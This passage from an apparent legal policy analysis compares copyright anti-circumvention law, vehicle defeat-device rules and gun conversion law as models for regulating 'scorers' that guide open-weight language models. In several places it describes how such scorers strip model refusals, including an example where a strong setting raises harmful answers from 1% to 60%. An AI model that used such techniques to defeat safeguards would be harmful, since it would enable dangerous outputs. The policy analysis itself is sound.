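- Its maker designed or produced it primarily for circumvention.
- It has only limited commercially significant uses apart from circumvention.
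- The distributor, or somebody working with the distributor, knowingly markets it for circumvention.

Section 1201 almost certainly doesn't cover guidance. A refusal limits what a model writes, not access to a copyrighted work, and anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model already has all its weights. In a 2004 case about printer cartridges, a federal appeals court held that a lock doesn't control access to a program if people can read the program another way.

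The three conditions could still serve as a pattern for a new law, since they separate general scorers from hostile ones fairly well. The friendliness scorer meets none of them, but the same file would meet the third if its seller advertised it as a way to stop refusals. The hostile scorer meets the first condition whatever its seller calls it. It probably meets the second too, unless enough safety testers buy it to count as a significant use.

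The developer of the poorly protected model would have no duties, and might even benefit. In the case about unlocking encrypted DVDs, the trial judge rejected the argument that the discs' encryption was too weak to count as protection. A developer could therefore threaten to sue when someone bypasses its model's refusals, even if that takes only minutes, and would have less reason to improve them. Companies have also tried to use section 1201 against rivals' accessories, including the printer cartridges and, in another 2004 case, remote controls for garage doors. Appeals courts rejected both claims, but an AI developer that sold its own guidance service might still claim that a competitor's scorer is a circumvention tool.

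Critics mainly complain that section 1201 has discouraged security research. In 2001 Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his colleagues withdrew a paper about weaknesses in a music-protection scheme after the recording industry threatened legal action. They presented it about four months later, after going to court themselves. That summer, the FBI arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer, after he spoke at a hacker conference in Las Vegas. His employer sold a program that unlocked Adobe's electronic books. Prosecutors later dropped the charges against him, and a jury acquitted the company.

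The act permanently exempts encryption research and security testing, but many researchers found the conditions too narrow. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can also grant temporary exemptions, which have included good-faith security research since 2015. The temporary exemptions allow researchers to break a lock but not to distribute the tool they used to break it. Under a similar rule for guidance, a university could attack a model with its own hostile scorer but couldn't give the scorer to another university that wanted to check the result.

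In 2024 the Copyright Office recommended against an exemption for research into bias and other faults in generative AI. It thought the obstacles to this research came mainly from companies' control over their online services, not from section 1201. Researchers studying open-weight models don't face those obstacles, so a ban on scorers without a good research exemption would take away one of the advantages of having the weights.

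### Guns that people can readily convert

Law-enforcement agencies reported about 1,600 untraceable homemade guns in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. Under the Gun Control Act of 1968, a firearm includes a weapon that "may readily be converted" to fire a projectile with an explosive. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the Supreme Court rejected, by seven votes to two, a challenge to a 2022 rule that treats some kits of gun parts that buyers finish at home as firearms. Companies may still sell those kits, but they need a licence and must keep records, add serial numbers and check buyers' backgrounds.

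The Court's test has two parts. There must be a weapon, which can be unfinished if its intended function is obvious, just as people call an unassembled table a table. It must also be easy to convert. The firearms agency, ATF, considers the time, ease, expertise and equipment required, and whether other necessary parts are available. The Court's benchmark was the starter pistol, which the act mentions and which an untrained person can convert in less than an hour. In a government test, a newcomer finished one of the kits in 21 minutes. The justices left open how much more work a kit could need before it no longer met the test.

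Ease of conversion alone would be a poor test for open-weight models, because Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that nearly all of them would meet it. It would be better to ask first whether the model has dangerous abilities, as the Court's requirement that there be a weapon suggests. A model with little dangerous knowledge could be easy to convert without being a serious threat.

ATF's question about the availability of other parts causes a further problem. A model that only a skilled team can alter might suddenly become easy for anyone to convert once somebody publishes a scorer for it. If its legal status changed too, the developer could be in breach of a rule it had met at release. A fairer rule would consider the scorers that a careful developer could have expected.

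This definition wouldn't cover either kind of scorer on its own. ATF accepts that the act doesn't let it regulate separate parts such as barrels and triggers. Other laws deal directly with conversion devices. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1127 (Gabriel)* (2025), the state's definition of a machine gun includes a part "designed and intended solely and exclusively" for converting a weapon into one. The friendliness scorer would fall outside a definition worded this way. The hostile scorer might too, because its author could say that safety teams use it to check refusals. That argument would be weaker under copyright law, which uses the word "primarily".

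AB 1127 added a rule for the base product. According to CalMatters, since 1 July 2026 licensed dealers in California may not sell certain semiautomatic pistols that people can readily convert into machine guns by attaching a conversion device by hand or with common household tools. According to the committee's analysis, the rule covers only pistols that can be converted without further engineering, and a token obstacle doesn't exempt a pistol. The version it analysed would also require gun companies to take reasonable steps to prevent people from installing conversion devices.

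Under a similar rule for AI, refusals that a ready-made scorer could defeat would count as a token obstacle, so the developer would have to change the model itself. Gun manufacturers can use other designs, and the Office of Assemblymember Gabriel (2026), who wrote the bill, says the bill encourages them to make pistols that are harder to convert. AI developers have no equally dependable alternative, since even filtering the training data helps only with some subjects. A strict version of the rule would therefore come close to banning the release of highly capable open-weight models.

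Courts disagree about laws of this kind. Gun-rights groups dropped their first lawsuit against California, but the Justice Department (2026) sued the state on the day the sales ban began, arguing that the ban violates the constitutional right to bear arms. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. State Of California* shows that a judge refused to block the law immediately and scheduled a preliminary injunction hearing for 8 September. The Second Amendment Foundation is seeking an injunction in a separate case, according to HuntingLife's *SAF Files Motion for Preliminary Injunction in CA Glock Ban Lawsuit* (2026). CBS News' *Maryland's attorney general praises court ruling keeping state's "Glock ban" in effect* reports that a similar law in Maryland remains in force.

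A federal judge temporarily blocked Connecticut's version on 30 September. Hutchison (2026) reports in *Federal Court Gives Connecticut Glock Ban The Heave-Ho* that the judge saw no adequate explanation of why a pistol made that day needed no regulation but an identical one made a day later did. The right to bear arms is unlikely to protect language models, though free-speech arguments might. The judge's objection could still apply to a rule that covered only new open-weight models, since equally convertible older ones would remain available. Anyone could also copy the older models for almost nothing, which isn't true of pistols.

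### How much a person has to know

The laws also differ in what a person must know or intend before breaking them:

| Law | Object | Duty-holder | Mental state | Enforcement point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act, tampering | Emission controls on a vehicle in use | Anyone who removes or disables them | Knowledge | Workshops and vehicle owners |
| Clean Air Act, parts | Parts with a principal effect of defeating controls | Makers, sellers and installers | Knew or should have known how customers would use the part | Manufacture, sale and installation |
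| Copyright act, section 1201 | Circumvention tools | Makers and distributors | Usually none for civil claims; wilfulness and a financial motive for crimes | Distribution, often through private lawsuits |
| Gun Control Act | Guns, including some kits | Makers, importers and dealers | Wilfulness for licensing, records and serial numbers; knowledge for background checks | Licensing and sale |
| California's AB 1127, sales ban | Readily convertible pistols | Licensed dealers | None stated | Sale by a dealer |

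In a separate opinion in the VanDerStok case, Justice Kavanaugh worried that businesses acting in good faith might not know which kits counted as firearms. The wilfulness requirement protects them because the government must prove that they knew their conduct was unlawful. Justice Sotomayor replied that manufacturers can ask ATF to classify a product before they sell it. An AI testing agency could offer a similar service for scorers, at least to companies that want certainty.

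The Clean Air Act's "should know" standard would suit companies that sell scorers. It depends on what a reasonable seller would have found out, so it gives a business a reason to test its product. A wilfulness standard would excuse a firm that never tested, while a rule that ignored knowledge and intent would punish a student whose politeness scorer unexpectedly weakened refusals. "Should know" would be harsher on volunteers, and lawmakers might want to require actual knowledge before holding them liable.

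### When one file can protect or harm

An inspector can usually tell what a pistol converter is for by examining it, but may not be able to do the same with a scorer, because a scorer's effect also depends on the guidance strength. Suppose a safety team trains a scorer to give harmful answers 1 and refusals 0, and that without guidance a model answers a dangerous request once in 100 attempts. At a strength of −5, the model answers about once in 15,000 attempts. At +5, with the same scorer, it answers 60% of the time.

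A test based on a scorer's principal effect gives no clear answer here. Judging the person who chose the setting is easier, and the law already takes this approach with people who disable emission controls, under the tampering ban, and with those who make a substantial modification, under EU law. If the hardware shop used the safety team's scorer at −5, it would be protecting its customers. A company that used the same scorer at +5 and sold access would be selling a model with its refusals removed.

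Evidence about the seller can also show what a product is for. A report carried by ArcaMax describes a dispute over the Ghost Gunner, a machine for making guns at home. Its website indicated that buyers in California would get another machine, the Coast Runner, instead. The defendants argued that the Commerce Department classifies the Coast Runner as a general-purpose machine. The judge replied that the Ghost Gunner has the same classification, and inferred from the timing that the new machine was meant as "an end-run around the law". A court could examine a scorer's advertising, instructions and default strength in the same way. It would have much less evidence if the scorer were uploaded anonymously with no description.

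All of these rules work less well on software, because it is easy to copy. The Clean Air Act allows a separate penalty for each defeat part, so the potential fine grows with the seller's business. A volunteer can publish a scorer once for 10,000 people to download, without making any profit that a fine could take away. Serial numbers wouldn't help investigators much, because every copy would have the same number and anyone could remove it. By the time copyright owners won their case over the DVD program, people had already copied it around the world, and some had printed its code on T-shirts.
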